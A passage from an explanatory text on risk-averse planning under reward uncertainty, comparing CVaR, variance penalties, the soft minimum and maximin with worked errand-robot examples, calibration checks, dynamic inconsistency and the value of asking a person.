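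The caution in the formula comes from the designer's decision to assume an adversary, so the formula doesn't show that an agent should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, and in that version uncertainty raises an answer's score.

Hahami and colleagues also warn about small ensembles. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent. By the same formula, reducing the error to 20 per cent would take 51 models. Estimating the exact expression from a few scores tends to give too high a value, and at small β one low score can dominate the estimate. They therefore recommend the variance penalty as the default.

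At small β, however, the variance penalty can push an answer's value below the lowest score that any model gave it, which no weighting of the models could justify. In the errand, at β = 0.5, the penalty gives the shortcut a value of −40, although its worst return is −20. It also gives the detour a value of 2.4, while the exact formula gives −0.5. The robot would therefore take the detour when it should wait, because the variance doesn't reflect that the detour's one unusual return is bad.

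### An early comparison of penalties

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared four cautious planners on simulated 12-by-12 grids. Two subtracted 1 or 100 times the variance of each state's reward from its average. The other two used the lowest reward in a sample of 10 or 100 reward functions. The robot learned about the true reward from answers to questions during the test.

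A robot that subtracted the variance with a coefficient of 1 achieved the best combination of true reward and low variance, and reached the optimal policy fastest. Its routes consistently had less variance across the posterior than those of a robot that planned for the average, but they earned much less true reward while it was still uncertain. This loss disappeared at about the time the averaging robot also became optimal, because the cautious robot had almost identified the true reward by then.

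The coefficient of 1 has no special meaning outside this test. If a designer multiplied every reward by 10, the averages would rise tenfold and the variances a hundredfold, so a coefficient of 1 would act like a coefficient of 10 in the original units. Liampas also averaged the results over many maps, so they don't show whether the cautious planners prevented rare disasters. The study is better evidence that caution reduces performance less as the robot learns. It also illustrates what Liampas calls "blindness to success", in which a robot stays in states it is sure about and neglects its goal.

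### Grounds for a setting

Brown and colleagues leave the setting to the user's tolerance for risk. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, tried to measure this tolerance by fitting a CVaR model to the choices of each of 792 people who had played a two-stage game. Allowing for risk aversion improved the fit for about 40 per cent of the players, many of whom had an estimated q below 0.2. When the researchers simulated players with known values of q and estimated q from their choices, the rank correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.71, so the measurement is informative but rough.

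These results suggest that people differ widely, which is a reason not to give every user the same q. But the stakes in the game were very low, and someone who is relaxed about a game may still want a robot to be careful with a garden. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user.

Reversibility is another common reason for choosing more or less caution, but the returns should usually account for it. Suppose someone could repair the ground, which would raise the shortcut's return under H3 from −20 to −6. A robot that plans for CVaR would then take the shortcut at any q above about 0.36 instead of 0.54. If the damage is permanent, the −20 already reflects that, and lowering q as well would count the permanence twice. A lower q makes more sense when the designer knows that a loss would be permanent but can't quantify it.

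A designer can also start from a guarantee. If the project can tolerate a 5 per cent chance of falling short, then q is 0.05. When that chance is hard to choose, it may be easier to fix the required return and look for the plan most likely to reach it:

| Required return | Wait | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

This works well for tasks with a natural threshold for success, but like the quantile objective, it ignores the size of a failure and relies on the posterior's probabilities. The correlation level r in Liu and colleagues' method also leads to a guarantee, but the designer still has to choose r.

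The designer can test those percentages on held-out cases by collecting decisions for which the right reward later became clear and checking how often the true return fell below the predicted 5 per cent quantile. If this happened in 15 per cent of the cases, the posterior was overconfident, and a nominal q of 0.05 was really about 0.15. The check needs many cases, because with only 20 there is about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no shortfalls even when the 5 per cent prediction is correct.

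CVaR is harder to check than a quantile because it depends on the size of the losses in the tail. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small probability of an extreme loss can change CVaR by any amount. A quantile changes little if that probability is well below q.

Hahami and colleagues note that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the agent's real uncertainty. They suspect that hand-tuned coefficients may partly correct for poor calibration. Part of the problem comes from the training data, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the annotator was 51 or 99 per cent sure. They recommend training on annotators' stated confidence instead.

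An agent can pass a weak calibration test by keeping a set of probabilities too wide to be useful. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, therefore also require what they call *sharp calibration*, which means that no other calibrated method gives a narrower set.

Calibration can correct what a given q means, but it can't determine how much risk people should accept. It is also of little use on ground unlike any in the held-out cases, where the errand robot needs the most help.

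### Caution as evidence arrives

A designer doesn't need to raise q as the robot learns, because the robot's behaviour already changes with its posterior. At q = 0.05, the errand robot waits. Suppose it then sees wheel tracks across the ground, which are ten times as likely if crossing isn't ruinous. The probability of H3 falls from 0.05 to about 0.005, and the detour's CVaR rises from −2 to 4.3, so the robot takes the detour. A maximin robot would keep waiting as long as H3 stayed in its set.

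If the designer does change the parameter, the direction of the change affects whether the agent's evaluations stay consistent over time. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies this for the soft minimum, whose risk aversion is 1/β. With constant risk aversion, the evaluations stay consistent. For risk aversion that can only fall, the paper proves a weaker property called rejection consistency: an agent that is sure to reject a plan tomorrow, whatever it learns, already rejects it today. An agent whose risk aversion rises could accept a plan today and be certain to reject it tomorrow.

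### Plans that the robot abandons

Even with a constant q, a robot that plans for CVaR may later depart from its own plan. Gagne and Dayan's example of this involves chance outcomes, but the same numbers work for uncertainty about the reward. In this version, a robot sets out across a field and will learn halfway whether anyone minds it crossing.

| Plan | Nobody minds (0.90) | People mind a little (0.09) | People mind a lot (0.01) |
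|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back if anyone minds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on regardless | 2 | 1 | −2 |

At q = 0.10, the tail consists of the last two columns. Carrying on has a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and turning back has 0, so the robot sets out planning to carry on.

Halfway across, the robot learns that somebody minds. The last two hypotheses now have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, so the worst 10 per cent is the last column alone. Carrying on scores −2 and turning back scores 0, so the robot turns back, although its original plan had already allowed for this news. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

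The robot can avoid the reversal by *precommitting*, which means judging every later choice by the CVaR it calculated at the start. To do this, it multiplies q by the factor by which the original adversary raised the probability of the news. Here the adversary raised that probability tenfold, from 0.10 to 1, so q also rises from 0.10 to 1. With q at 1, the robot plans for the average and carries on.

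Under precommitment, bad news can make a robot take more risks. Gagne and Dayan simulated a grid with a reward of 3 for reaching a goal, a loss of 2 for quitting and a loss of 15 for falling into lava. With q at 0.18, the precommitted agent kept heading for the goal even after it slipped into the row next to the lava. It would have tried to quit if it had started in that row with the same q. This seems a poor way to treat uncertainty about what people want, because evidence that people mind what the robot is doing would make it less careful.

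Another remedy is *nested CVaR*, which calculates CVaR one stage at a time, starting from the last. In the field example, the robot would turn back after bad news, so its initial plan includes turning back then. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) points out that precommitment can be written in the same nested form if q can change from stage to stage.

With a constant q, nested CVaR compounds caution across stages. Gagne and Dayan describe an agent that could lose 5 points only if four events, each with a 10 per cent chance, happened in a row, a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. With q at 0.10 for every stage, the agent accepted a guaranteed loss of 4 points to avoid that risk. A designer who uses nested CVaR therefore has to consider how many times the robot will re-evaluate its plan.

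Other risk measures mostly have the same problem. Shapiro and Li cite proofs that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the average and the worst case can be built up stage by stage from measures of the same kind. If the measure doesn't have to be coherent, the soft minimum also qualifies. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that it is the only family that does under a mild extra condition, even with just two periods. This result doesn't apply to nested CVaR, because its value also depends on when the agent learns things.

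The soft minimum stays consistent because maximising it means minimising the average of exp(−X/β). The robot can split that average by what it might learn, so the best response to each possible observation is also part of the best overall plan. This is expected utility with a curved utility function, so defenders of averaging can reasonably cite the result as support.

Maximin can be inconsistent too when the evidence is noisy. In the earlier example with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), a maximin robot decides to follow a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, because this guarantees an expected return of 8. After the signal arrives, both hypotheses are still possible, and the robot has no prior to update. The plan that the signal indicates could still return 0, so the robot switches to the plan that always returns 7.

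Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals as a change of game. If an opponent must choose the hypothesis before the signal appears, the robot should follow the signal. If the opponent can choose afterwards, the robot should take the sure 7. The robot's receiving a signal doesn't change what people want, so the first game describes reward uncertainty better, and the robot has good reason to keep its plan.

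A condition called *rectangularity* also prevents the reversal. It requires the set of probabilities to include every combination of signal probabilities and beliefs the robot might hold after each signal. In this example, the set would have to allow for a signal that is always wrong. The robot would then take the sure 7 from the start, which is consistent but gives up a point of guaranteed return.

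### Asking instead of acting

When a robot can ask someone which hypothesis is true, its level of caution affects how much the answer is worth. With a reliable answer, the errand robot would get 10 under H1, 5 under H2 and 0 under H3. The table compares the CVaR of these returns with the CVaR of the robot's best plan if it doesn't ask.

| q | Choice without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
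| 0.05 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.07 | Wait or detour (tied) | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | Detour | 0.5 |
| 0.54 | Detour or shortcut (tied) | 2.7 |
| 1.00 | Shortcut | 1.45 |

The answer is worth most near the settings where two plans tie. At q = 0.05 it is worth nothing, because the robot plans only for H3, like a maximin robot, and would wait anyway. If asking took away even a fraction of a point, this very cautious robot would wait without asking.

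A designer who wants the robot to ask may therefore need a separate rule, such as asking whenever the choice changes within the range of q the designer considers reasonable. If the range is 0.10 to 0.40, the robot takes the detour throughout and doesn't need to ask. If it is 0.05 to 0.20, the robot might wait or take the detour depending on q, so it should ask. The designer then has to justify a range instead of an exact number.

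For language models, Hahami and colleagues mention a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. This helps when reward models disagree, but the ensemble tests showed that they can also share an error, and the method would then not send the case to the judge.

Liampas's robot chose the questions that it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Each question offered several reward functions, and the simulated person picked the one that worked best on each map. With ten maps per question, the robot identified the true reward function after one question, which required ten answers. An earlier method that used a single map needed about 50 questions to come close. But the simulated person already knew the true reward function, and a real person would find the comparisons much harder. Some robots also have no time to ask. A car that meets an unknown object at speed has to act on the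 level of caution its designer chose beforehand.
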